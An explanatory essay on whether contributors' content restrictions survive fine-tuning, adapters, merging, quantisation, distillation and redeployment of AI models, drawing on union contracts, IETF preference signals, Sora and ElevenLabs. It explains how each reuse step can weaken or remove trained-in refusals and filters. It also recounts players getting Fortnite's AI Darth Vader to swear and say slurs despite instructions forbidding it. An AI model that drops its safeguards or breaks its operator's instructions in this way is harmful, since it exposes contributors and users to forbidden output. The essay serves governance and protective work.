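# Can a data contributor's content restrictions survive fine-tuning, distillation and redeployment of an AI model?

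## What contributors ask for and how models are reused

A content restriction is a condition that a data contributor places on what an AI model built with their data may produce. The contributor may be a voice actor, an author, an archive or a hospital. The condition is often simple to state, but models are usually reused. Other developers retrain them, shrink them, combine them with other models, imitate them and run them in new products, and the condition can be lost at any of these steps.

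Two invented contributors serve as examples. An audiobook narrator lets a company build a digital replica of her voice, a synthetic copy that can read any text aloud. She forbids slurs and political advertising and keeps the right to withdraw the voice. A novelist lets a developer train a language model on her books, on condition that the model never reproduces them word for word.

Publishers Weekly reported in November 2024 that HarperCollins was offering authors a share of $5,000 per book for three years of use by an unnamed AI company. The deal limits output to 200 consecutive words and/or 5 percent of a book's text, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. The Australian Society of Authors asked what assurance an AI company could give that it would remove the data after the three years. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) note in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative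 AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that voice actors have objected to unlimited use of their voices because it cuts into their income. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) describe in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* how fifteen British choirs helped build a training dataset for an art exhibition. The choirs agreed to the training, but they do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

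### How data becomes weights

A generative AI model takes in text or sound as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a prediction. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and there are often billions of them. Before training, both the weights and the predictions are close to random.

Training sets the weights by correcting them slightly after each example. The training program gives the model a stretch of the novelist's text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the word she wrote, then moves each weight a tiny distance in the direction that would have made that word more probable. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L measures the error on this example and η is a small number that scales the step. A voice model learns in much the same way, except that it predicts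 sound from written text.

After training, each weight is the sum of small adjustments from many examples, and the influence of any one book is spread across the whole model. The weights file contains no list of sources. Ohm (2024), in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, points out that anyone who receives a model can use its full power without having the training data or knowing what was in it.

This is why a condition on a file does not carry over to what the model learned from it. The condition is recorded separately from the content, in a licence, a metadata field or a contract, while training uses only the content. Even if the novelist printed her clause on the first page of every book, the model would only get slightly better at predicting similar clauses.

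The exception is memorisation, where a model can sometimes reproduce a passage of its training data word for word. The weights then in effect contain a copy, though nobody can find it by reading them. The novelist's restriction is aimed at this kind of reproduction.

The legal terms on datasets often don't cover the models trained on them. In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) assembled 61 collections of recorded speech, about half of which include speakers with dysarthria, a speech disorder with neurological causes. Only a minority of the 26 licences and agreements behind the recordings specify which terms carry over to a trained model. The agreement for the largest collection of impaired speech treats trained models as "Results" rather than "Data", provided they include no more than a trivial portion of the recordings. The recipient may use Results commercially, even after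 the agreement ends. A model that can output its training recordings may fall outside this definition, so Muller and colleagues require each model to be tested for this before they release it. Another institution's agreement covers "any derived data", which they read as broad enough to include a trained model.

The law is unclear on whether a model is a copy or adaptation of the dataset behind it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, holds that it is not, but concedes that the question is unsettled. With medical data, there may also be no single condition to pass on. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that pool decades of public datasets, with consent terms ranging from a ban on re-identifying patients to a general permission for health research.

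### Refusing training and restricting output

A refusal to let data be used for training differs from a content restriction and is much easier to state. It concerns one event that either happens or does not, and the party collecting the data is responsible for honoring it. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which writes internet standards), defines AI training as using an asset to modify the learned parameters, or weights, of a generative model. In its example format, a publisher can refuse with "train-ai=n".

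Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposed a shared way for websites to say "no AI training" in robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to automated crawlers. OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, that it would honour the signal. Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic made similar commitments. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks adoption by four such large companies could make it the standard in practice. She also reports that the IETF group has nearly settled its definition of training but still disputes the broader category of "AI use".

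None of this helps the narrator. The draft vocabulary lets a publisher allow or disallow each of three uses (training, input to a model, and search), but it has no term for what a trained model may generate. Her condition covers scripts that future users will write, and someone has to judge whether each one is political advertising. The condition also has to hold for as long as any copy of the voice exists. Hutiri and colleagues argue that consent at the training stage leaves contributors to choose between accepting all future uses forever and not contributing.

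Contributors can easily state a refusal, but Keller and Thomson write that preferences are not a security mechanism and that the recipient chooses whether to follow them. One passage of their draft would require developers to pass on contributors' preferences with any model they distribute, though whether to keep that passage is an open issue.

### The forms of reuse

The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026 (*Spanner*, 2026). Many are derivative models, made from another model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models descend from which. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Intermediaries, organisations that adapt and repackage other developers' models, do much of this work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues,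 2025) describes them as a new layer between the original developer and the user.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. The new model keeps the old one's design and most of its abilities, such as imitating a voice or reproducing a memorised book. It keeps a trained-in restriction only to the extent that the new training happens not to change it, because fine-tuning does not separate the weights that produce a refusal from the rest. Fine-tuning can also be cheap. Ohm calculated in 2024 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 10,000 sentences would cost about $8.

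A method that takes less computation leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores its weights in large tables, and LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, less than half of one percent as many. An adapter is therefore a small file that is easy to share. It can counteract the narrator's restrictions without changing the original file, so a check on that file would not detect this. And if her replica is itself an adapter on top of a general speech model, someone can move it to another copy of that model that has no restrictions.

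Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It needs no training data and little computing power, but the models must share a design and usually derive from the same original model. Each model's abilities tend to carry over in part. A restriction may too, but merging with a model that lacks it tends to weaken it. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports that users of CivitAI, a marketplace mainly for image models, can combine two uploaded models on the site.

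Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, where each weight must take one of sixteen levels. Quantisation adds no new data and is meant to keep behaviour the same, but rounding changes nearly every weight slightly. If the original model was only slightly more likely to refuse a request than to comply, the quantised copy can comply instead. Of the eighteen direct descendants of Granite 3.1, thirteen were quantised copies.

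In distillation, a developer collects outputs from an existing model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. The student receives none of the teacher's weights and can have a different design and owner. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so the method also works on a model whose weights are secret. Anything in the collected outputs can carry over to the student, but the teacher's refusals carry over only if the developer asks questions that provoke them and keeps them in the data. Contributors also become harder to trace. Hutiri and colleagues note that after two or three generations of training on synthetic data, nobody can identify the people whose work made that data possible.

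Redeployment can leave the weights unchanged. Another company runs the same file in its own product, but without the original software: the filter that blocked slurs, the standing instructions that the first operator placed ahead of each request, the usage logs, and the switch for turning off the narrator's voice.

### Where a restriction can sit

A restriction can be put in four places. A developer can build it into the training data, for instance by cutting every political advertisement from the narrator's recordings or removing duplicate copies of a novel to make memorisation less likely. The developer can train it into the weights with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, or with machine unlearning, which tries to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The operator can put it in the software around the model, usually as an output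 filter that checks each result before the user gets it. The parties can also write it into a contract. Some designs fall between these categories because they keep each contributor's data apart from the shared weights, so that an operator can disconnect it later.

Control over the four depends mostly on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Users reach a hosted model only through its operator's service, while anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model.

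| Place of the restriction | Who controls it in a hosted model | Who controls it once others have downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, who can change it for the next version | Nobody, for the released version; anyone who trains it further picks the new data |
| Weights | The developer or operator | Whoever holds a copy |
| Surrounding software | The operator | Whoever runs the copy |
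| Contract | The contributor and the developer, plus the operator's terms for its users | The original parties; later users only if the terms reach them |

A host can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and shut the model down, but it loses these powers over any copy that someone else downloads. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about the most capable models, and it applies equally to a cloned voice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that developers then have no central point from which to observe use, though they can still monitor derivatives that others post publicly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosts can roll out a fix to everyone at once, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. If the narrator withdraws her voice, the operator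 of a hosted service can delete it that afternoon, but a company that released an open-weight replica can take down only its own download page and must ask other people to delete their copies.

Hosting a model does not guarantee that a restriction will last either. The restriction then depends on one company, which can drop the filter, change its policy or sell the model. Hosting also does not prevent distillation from the model's outputs.

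The contract is the only one of the four that needs no technical control over the copy, but it has to reach the person who holds the copy. A sample model licence in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) extends a use policy to derivative models and their outputs. It gives no warranty about the provenance of the training data, so the novelist's condition binds later users only if the developer has copied it into the use policy. Even then, later developers may drop the licence. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to become more permissive with each generation of derived models, sometimes against the upstream model's terms.

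### Accidental and deliberate loss

Developers sometimes remove restrictions by accident. A game studio might fine-tune the narrator's voice on shouted battle dialogue and weaken a refusal in the process. An app developer might quantise the model for phones and leave out the filter, not knowing it was a separate program. They often cannot tell what they have broken. Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 individual creators of image models and describe them as having limited knowledge of how the original model was trained or how others will use theirs. Documentation is also becoming less common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

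Other people remove restrictions on purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to thousands of open-weight text models that developers have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A developer with this aim will test the result and try again until the restriction is gone.

The protections a contributor should ask for depend on whether she is guarding against accidental or deliberate loss of her restrictions. Clear documentation, a filter packaged with the weights, or a refusal that withstands ordinary fine-tuning may be enough for the game studio, which has no reason to want slurs in the narrator's voice. A political campaign that wants her voice for an advertisement can discard the documentation and the filter, and can choose its fine-tuning data to break the refusal. Accidental loss can also make deliberate removal unnecessary, because the campaign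 can use the studio's weakened version once it has been posted online.

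## Writing a restriction that can be checked

The narrator can hold the game studio or the political campaign to her condition only if it defines what counts as a breach. "No slurs" doesn't specify which words count, in which languages, or whether a villain in a novel may use them. A written definition can settle these questions in advance, but some kinds of restriction are much easier to define and check than others.

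### Five kinds of restriction

A ban on listed words is the easiest restriction to check. A speech-recognition program transcribes the audio and compares the transcript with the list. The check should use the audio rather than the user's typed script, because a user can misspell a banned word so that it looks harmless but still sounds right. The list has to name the languages it covers and include plurals and compounds. Even then, the program will sometimes transcribe words incorrectly, and some slurs also have innocent meanings.

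Verbatim copying is also easy to measure, because the output can be compared directly with the book. The simplest measure is the longest run of consecutive words that appears in both. It misses copying with light edits. If a model changes every twentieth word of a page, the longest run is 19 words, although 95 percent of the page matches. A second measure catches this by counting how many words of a passage match the book in the same order.

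A length limit also has to specify whether it applies to each answer or to all answers together. For a 90,000-word novel, the 5 percent limit in the HarperCollins deal is 4,500 words. A user who asks for 200 words at a time stays within the deal's limit on consecutive words but exceeds the 5 percent limit with the 23rd answer. Nobody will notice without adding up the answers.

Checking a ban on a topic, such as politics or sex, means judging each output, usually with a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be about the topic and flags any score above a threshold. The classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it inherits any vagueness in the definition they used. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 scripts and each marks five as political, but only two scripts are on both lists. They agree on just a quarter of the eight scripts that either of them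 flagged, even though they agree on 94 of the 100 overall. A contributor can run this exercise before signing and rewrite the definition until the reviewers mostly agree on which scripts to flag.

Restrictions on identity cover a person's voice, face or style. To compare voices, a speaker-recognition model turns each recording into a list of numbers, so that recordings of the same person get similar lists. The checker measures how similar two lists are and treats the voices as the same if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more disguised copies of the narrator, but it also flags more strangers who sound like her. Face recognition works similarly. Style is much harder to check, because many writers and painters share elements of a style and there is no agreed point at which a resemblance becomes a copy.

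Identity is hard to define in contracts too. The 2025 Interactive Media Agreement, a contract between video game companies and the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA, covers a replica only if its output is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes in *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) that the phrase has no clear definition, so companies and the union may disagree about which performances it covers.

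Restrictions on context of use, such as advertising, politics or military work, are the hardest to check, because the output often doesn't show how it will be used. A recording of the sentence "Prices have doubled, and nobody in the capital seems to care" could be dialogue in a thriller, or a political advertisement if a campaign plays it over footage of its candidate. A checker that has only the audio must give the same answer in both cases, however good its classifier is. To distinguish them, it would need to know who ordered the recording, who paid for it and where it appeared.

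One way to get this information is to ask the performer about each job. SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Narrativ, an online platform where performers license voice replicas for audio advertisements, works this way. Performers can opt out of whole categories of advertising. For each job, the brand must name the product and supply a draft of the advertisement, and the performer accepts or declines. This suits a few advertisements at a time, but nobody could review every line for a service that reads out millions a day. Job-by-job approval also doesn't cover a copy of the replica that someone runs elsewhere.

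### Forbidding knowledge and forbidding a combination

The novelist's restriction forbids a piece of knowledge, the exact wording of her books. A model never trained on the books would satisfy it and could still do everything else its users want. So deleting the books from the training data, or removing their wording from the trained model, is at least the right kind of remedy.

The narrator's restriction forbids only slurs in her voice, a combination of two abilities that the model needs separately. It must be able to speak in her voice, because the company paid for that. It must also be able to pronounce any word in a script, and it may need to say slurs in other voices, for instance in a historical drama.

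A speech model's possible outputs can be pictured as a grid with a row for every voice and a column for every word. The model learns from many speakers how letters correspond to sounds, and from the narrator's recordings how she sounds. Its developer trains it to combine any voice with any word, which fills in the whole grid, including cells without a recording. A replica that could say only the words she had recorded would be useless for reading new books.

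The narrator wants to prevent the replica of her voice from saying certain things, but deleting data would not do this. She has probably never recorded a slur, so there is no recording of one to delete. Deleting the recordings she did make would remove her voice from the model entirely, and the product with it. Deleting every slur from other speakers' recordings would not stop the model from saying slurs, because it can work out a pronunciation from the spelling, as it does with invented names in a fantasy novel. Deleting political advertisements from her recordings might make the replica worse at the tone of a campaign spot, but it could still read one aloud.

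A restriction on a combination therefore needs a mechanism that checks for both parts when a request arrives, such as a filter that identifies which voice is in use or a refusal trained into the weights. Both leave the underlying ability in place, so anyone who removes the filter or refusal can use it again.

One contributor can need both kinds of remedy. If the narrator withdraws her voice altogether, deleting the whole row is the right remedy. The novelist may want the model to go on discussing her plots and quoting a line in a review, so the developer has to remove the wording without removing what the model knows about the books. Deleting the licensed files would not remove any passages the model learned from reviews and pirated copies. A user can also paste in a chapter and ask the model to repeat it. Changing the model to prevent that would mean removing its general ability to copy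 text, which people need for ordinary editing.

### What performers can now specify

SAG-AFTRA's members ratified the Interactive Media Agreement on July 9, 2025, with 95 percent in favour, according to TRT World's *Can AI replace humans behind your favorite game characters?* The vote ended a nearly year-long strike in which AI was the central issue. The agreement covers Activision, Electronic Arts and several other companies, and runs until October 2028.

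Under SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement, a company that wants to use a performer's replica must first describe the planned use and get her written consent. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025), based on a summary of the deal, lists the required disclosures, including the game's genre, the size of the role, and whether the content is sexual or violent or involves slurs. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, found the full text consistent with the summary. The full text requires a "reasonably specific description", which the performer must sign separately.

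This disclosure doesn't forbid anything, but Slator also reports that consent lapses automatically if the use no longer matches the description. A company that described a role without slurs would have no consent to generate them, so the performer gets a content restriction indirectly. That restriction is only as precise as the description, and a "reasonably specific" description is much less precise than a list of words.

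The company must also disclose whether it will use the replica for real-time generation, where the game produces new speech during play. Nobody can listen to every line before release, as they could with dialogue generated in advance, so the performer consents to lines that do not exist yet, and the description can cover only what the company intends. The minimum pay for real-time generation is higher, at 7.5 times the union's basic rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*.

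Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, which stops the company from generating new material with the replica, unless the company has already built the replica into a game for live speech. During the negotiations, SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) described consent to live generation as lasting "in perpetuity". For a performer who wants to be able to withdraw, consenting to live speech is therefore a much bigger commitment than consenting to a fixed set of lines.

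The two sides also disagreed over how to word the definition of live generation. The employers defined it as producing "voiced dialogue". The union wanted "vocal material", because screams and monster noises do not necessarily count as dialogue. The final agreement, as Davis+Gilbert describe it, refers to voiced dialogue.

Companies must provide a usage report within 90 days of a game's release. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the report must show which characters used a replica and how the company calculated the pay. A performer can use it to find where her voice appears, but to learn whether the replica says a slur, she would still have to check the game's dialogue. If the speech is generated live, there is no complete set of lines to check.

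Performers outside such agreements can have far less say. On June 22, 2026, the Agents of Young Performers Association published an *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026), in which it accused an unnamed studio with an international children's franchise of insisting that child voice actors accept AI use of their voices in all the franchise's commercial assets, on a "take it or leave it" basis. Euronews' *Peppa Pig controversy as Hasbro introduce AI clause for child actors* (2026) identified the company as Hasbro and the series as *Peppa Pig*, citing reports. Hasbro said it could not comment on specific contracts and was committed to protecting child performers, according to TheWrap's *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*. The letter has gathered more than 2,000 signatures.

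Under the video game agreement, a company generally cannot ask a performer, when it first hires them, for consent to use a replica in other games. Franchises are an exception, so consent that covers a whole franchise is not unusual in itself. But the company must then describe the intended use, and the performer can hold it to that description. The clause in the association's letter appears to have no comparable limit.

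The association wants contracts with children to exclude AI use entirely. A full exclusion is simpler to check than a restriction on content, because any replica of the child's voice would be a breach, whatever it was used to say.

### What machine-readable signals can express

Some contributors might hope to attach machine-readable restrictions to their files. The oldest such signal, robots.txt, applies to crawlers before any training, and only on sites whose owner has written the file. The narrator handed her recordings directly to a company, so no crawler was involved. The newer "no AI training" signal goes in the same file and is a simple refusal.

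The IETF's working group on AI preferences considered going further. In October 2025 its discussion shifted from categories based on inputs towards categories based on outputs, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). This shift had stalled by March 2026. According to the IETF's minutes (2026), the proposed "ai-output" category had seemed promising but had since drawn criticism, and the group had removed many of the contentious terms from its draft.

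The draft's categories have varied between versions. The version that Keller and Thomson published on August 19, 2026 has only two, AI training and search, and they mark both as lacking consensus. Even if the group added an output category, this format could record only a yes or a no for it, not a list of slurs or a word limit.

A contributor who adds a condition by hand could end up granting more permission than she intended. Suppose the novelist allows training but appends a limit, writing "train-ai=y;max-words=50". The format permits such additions, but the August version defines none of them, and software that follows it must ignore any it does not recognise. It would treat her statement as unconditional permission. She would do better to publish "train-ai=n" and give permission in a contract, since Keller and Thomson expect a specific agreement to override the general signal. The IETF's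 *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that participants also wanted signals to take account of private agreements.

Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of open licences, proposed a different system called CC signals in June 2025. These signals cover what an AI developer should give in return for using a collection of works, such as credit, money or other support. They do not limit what the trained model may generate. As of late 2026, neither contributor can express their restriction through any of these signals, so both will have to rely on written terms.

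### The two contributors' written rules

The narrator needs two rules because listeners can recognize a slur by ear but often can't recognize political advertising that way. The numbers in the table are examples, and a real contributor would have to negotiate their own.

| | Narrator: slurs | Narrator: political advertising | Novelist: verbatim text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Audio in her voice in which a listener can hear a word on the attached list, whatever the user typed | Any use of her voice that a candidate, party or campaign group publishes or pays for, or that urges people how to vote | 50 consecutive words from a listed book, or a 100-word passage in which at least 90 words match the book in order |
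| Borderline cases | Slurs in quotations and fictional dialogue count; innocent words that sound the same do not | Satire counts if it urges a vote; news reports and speeches by fictional candidates do not count unless a campaign uses them | Text that the user pasted in does not count, nor do summaries, translations or passages she quoted from others |
| Tolerated violation rate | 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests; 1 in 1,000 requests designed to produce a slur | 1 in 1,000 jobs in a yearly audit of customers' published recordings | 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests; 1 in 1,000 attempts to extract text, with at most 1,000 words recovered from any one book |
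| Derivatives covered | Every model that anyone makes from the replica by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation | The same, plus recordings that customers pass on to others | Every model that anyone makes from the licensed one by the same methods |
| Withdrawal | No new audio after 30 days; the company deletes the replica and her recordings; finished audiobooks stay on sale | The same, but customers also take down any recording that breaks the rule | No further training on her books; the developer deletes its copies; the rule still applies to existing models |

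Taken literally, the novelist's original wish would forbid even a common sentence like "She closed the door." Her 50-word limit is a quarter of the 200 words in the HarperCollins deal. It still allows a short quotation in a review, and the 90-in-100 test catches copying with small changes. She might reasonably want the restriction to cover translations too, but a word-by-word comparison can't detect those, so someone would have to judge each case.

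The contract should set a maximum violation rate above zero, even though both contributors may be reluctant to tolerate any violations. No finite test can show that the true rate is zero, so a contract that demands zero gives the parties no way to agree that a model has passed. The rate also has to suit the scale of the service. At 1 in 100,000, a service that reads out a million ordinary lines a day would produce about ten slurs a day in the narrator's voice. She could insist on a lower rate, but the company would have to run many more tests to confirm it. The rate should only decide whether a model passes its test. It should not excuse individual violations, and the company should still have to remove each one it learns about.

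An average can hide a serious failure. A model might reproduce the opening of the novelist's best-known book every time someone asks for it, but almost nothing else, and still average below 1 in 10,000 across a large and varied test. Her limit on the total recovered from each book guards against this, provided the testers try the opening of every chapter and the passages readers quote most.

For political advertising, the audit has to cover how customers used their recordings as well as what the model produced. The company needs to log who ordered each recording and for what purpose, and compare a sample of the log entries with what the customers published. The narrator could add a second rule about topics, such as requiring the replica to refuse any script that asks people to vote for a named candidate. This rule would be easier to test, but it would miss political advertisements that never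 mention voting.

Applying the rules for derivatives requires a way to recognise the narrator's voice after someone has merged or distilled the replica and renamed the result. She and the company could agree on a speaker-recognition model and set its threshold using recordings of other narrators of similar age and accent, so that no more than one in a hundred of them is mistaken for her. A panel of listeners could decide cases close to the threshold.

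She should also require the company to test each model in the form others will receive. If the company releases the weights, the next user can run the model without the company's output filter, so a test with the filter on is weak evidence of what that user can do.

Withdrawal needs its own definition because it can mean stopping new output, deleting the model or recalling finished work. SAG-AFTRA's comparison describes a clause that was under negotiation for the video game agreement in May 2025. Under it, a company that let its three-year right to unlimited use of a replica expire could no longer generate new material, but could keep using what it had already made for that game. The narrator's rule treats finished audiobooks the same way.

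A game that generates her speech live does not fit this division, because it still creates lines after release. If she accepted an exception like the one for strikes, the game could keep producing new lines in her voice for as long as people played it. She could refuse consent for live speech, or require the studio to replace her voice in an update within, say, six months of her withdrawal. The second option would work only for copies the studio can still update.

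## Blocking forbidden output in a hosted service

Both contributors' rules are easiest to enforce while the model runs only on one company's servers, because every request and output then passes through software the company controls. An output filter usually checks the request as well as the output.

### How a filter handles a request

Suppose a customer pastes in a chapter and asks for it in the narrator's voice. The service looks up the rules for that voice and checks the text against them. If a passage breaks a rule, the service refuses the request or sends it to a human moderator. The check is quick and uses little computing power because it happens before any audio is generated.

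If the text passes, the speech model generates the audio, and the filter checks a transcript of it against the same rules to catch slurs that were misspelled in the text. A speaker-recognition model can also confirm whose voice is in the recording, in case a customer has uploaded a copy of the narrator's voice under another name. Checking the audio costs more to run than checking the text and causes a delay. An audiobook publisher can wait a few minutes for a chapter, but a game character has to answer almost at once, so the service must check its speech in short pieces and hold each piece back until it passes.

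Finally, the service logs each request's sender, voice and text, along with the filter's result. The narrator's yearly audit of political advertising depends on this log. The operator also needs it to count the filter's mistakes and to answer customers who complain about a refusal.

Video services use the same sequence. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes classifiers that checked each prompt to Sora, the company's video generator, and could stop the request before generation. Further checks covered the finished video, including its frames and a transcript of its audio, in case the classifiers had missed a forbidden request. One of these checks was a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to monitor content.

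The novelist's filter only has to compare text with text. For every run of 50 words in her books, the operator can store a fingerprint, which is a short number that changes if any word changes. A 90,000-word novel has 89,951 such runs. As the model writes, the filter computes the fingerprint of the latest 50 words and stops the answer if it finds a match. Her limit of 1,000 recovered words per book is harder to enforce, because the operator has to add up matches across many answers, and a user with several accounts would look like several people.

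Enforcing her rule against near-copies, where 90 words in 100 match, conflicts with her withdrawal rule, which requires the developer to delete its copies of her books. Exact fingerprints miss edited passages, so the filter needs the text itself to detect near-copies. She would have to let the developer keep one copy that only the filter can use, or accept a filter that catches only exact copying.

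### Word lists, classifiers and instructions

A filter can use a word list, a classifier or both. A word list blocks the same words every time, and the operator can tell a customer which word caused a refusal. It works well for the narrator's ban on slurs, but it can't recognise a political advertisement.

A classifier can detect political uses of a synthetic voice, at least when the script itself is political. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, reports in *An update on our preparation for elections* that it uses a classifier designed to identify political content, alongside other automated checks and human reviewers. Such a classifier could flag a script that urges people to vote for a candidate, but not a neutral sentence that a campaign paid for.

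The third method is to put instructions for the model, such as "never use offensive language", ahead of each request. Instructions are easy to write and can cover almost anything a contributor can put into words, but they only work on models that interpret language. A simple text-to-speech model reads out whatever script it gets, so an instruction would either have no effect or be read aloud.

An instruction also depends on the model to apply it. The model receives the instruction together with the user's words and uses both to predict its reply. If the model gives the instruction too little weight, or misclassifies a forbidden reply as allowed, nothing else stops the output unless the operator has added a filter.

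The video game Fortnite gave a public example of this weakness on May 16, 2025, when its maker, Epic Games, added a Darth Vader who could talk with players. The character used a licensed AI replica of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had approved the replica. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote Vader's replies, and ElevenLabs' technology voiced them. Epic told Stephen Totilo's newsletter, Game File, that it had built both instructions and filters to prevent replies that broke its rules (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*).

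Fortnite's AI Darth Vader went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time, and by 8:30 people were sharing a clip of him swearing, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). A player had sworn at him, and he repeated the word while telling her that such vulgarity did not become her. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) cites a leaker's account of his instructions, which included "never say or repeat any offensive word". If that account is right, his instructions explicitly prohibited repeating the player's word.

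A word list would probably have caught this reply. Gemini produced Vader's lines as text before the voice model spoke them, so a filter between the two could have looked for the word. Epic has not explained why its filters let the reply through.

Epic said it pushed a fix within 30 minutes of the incident. In another clip from that morning, Vader appeared to say an anti-gay slur, and Epic said it had fixed that too. Kotaku reported that players still found ways to get him to say slurs after Epic had patched the swearing. The first fix dealt with one kind of failure, and players were looking for others. Hosting let Epic change the character for every player at once, but Epic could not recall the clips.

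Epic also made Vader leave the team of any player who kept trying, and the player could not recruit him again in that session. Unlike a filter alone, this limits how many attempts one player can make.

Nobody can now work out how often the replica broke its rules. Disney, which owns the character, announced that players could report anything Vader said, but that Epic would not store audio or transcripts of the conversations. This protects the privacy of players, many of whom are children, but leaves only reports and shared clips as evidence. A contract for the narrator could require a game studio to keep the lines spoken in her voice and delete what the players said.

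Epic later made a similar system available to people who build their own games inside Fortnite. Epic's *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes "safety layers on top of the model" and a rule against designing characters to get around them. Creators write part of each character's instructions, so they could weaken a restriction that exists only as an instruction. From version 41.30 onwards, creators cannot edit the personalities of 17 of Fortnite's own characters, according to Epic's documentation. A voice actor could ask for the same protection for a character that uses her replica.

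### Limits that contributors set themselves

In Fortnite, Epic decided what the replica could say. Sora and ElevenLabs have given people some control over how others use their likeness or voice.

When OpenAI launched the Sora app on September 30, 2025, users could create a "cameo", a reusable likeness of their face and voice, and choose who could put it in videos. They had almost no control over what those videos showed. Some found their likenesses expressing political views they opposed. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that people "don't want their cameo to say offensive things".

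In October OpenAI added a setting for restrictions. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* gives two of OpenAI's examples, "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word". These are almost the same as the narrator's two rules. Users wrote their restrictions in ordinary language, so they could forbid things OpenAI had not thought of. But the restrictions were instructions to Sora, and OpenAI said at the time that it was still working to make the feature more robust.

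OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters". By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could also turn on stricter safeguards that limited major changes to their appearance and embarrassing situations. They could withdraw access to their likeness at any time, and could see, delete or report any video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts. This let them find breaches that the automated checks had missed, although someone with a popular likeness would struggle to watch every video.

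The journalist Katie Notopoulos found one such video after she let anyone use her likeness. A stranger had made her appear pregnant, and his profile was full of similar videos of other women, which she recognised as fetish content. A filter that checked only her video would have detected a pregnant woman and nothing forbidden. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that any classifier could protect people from this, because there are so many fetishes. The narrator's ban on political advertising has the same difficulty.

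Personal restrictions also depend on the service knowing whose likeness it is generating. The Columbia Journalism Review reported a test in which Sora did not depict people unless the user tagged their cameo. However, the detection company Reality Defender created deepfakes on Sora within a day, using more sophisticated methods. A restriction attached to a cameo may do nothing when someone generates the same face without the cameo.

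The setting no longer exists. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026, less than seven months after introducing the restrictions. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI said developers' access to the model would end on September 24 and promised to delete users' data after any final export period. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that the company intended to bring Sora back, but a new version need not include the old restrictions. Closing the service stopped people from making new videos there but did not affect videos they had already downloaded.

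ElevenLabs offers a narrower form of control. People can share clones of their own voices in its Voice Library and earn money when paying customers use them. They can turn on Live Moderation, which checks whether the text of a request belongs to a prohibited category. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum*, last updated in March 2026, states that these checks are "not guaranteed" to stop such text.

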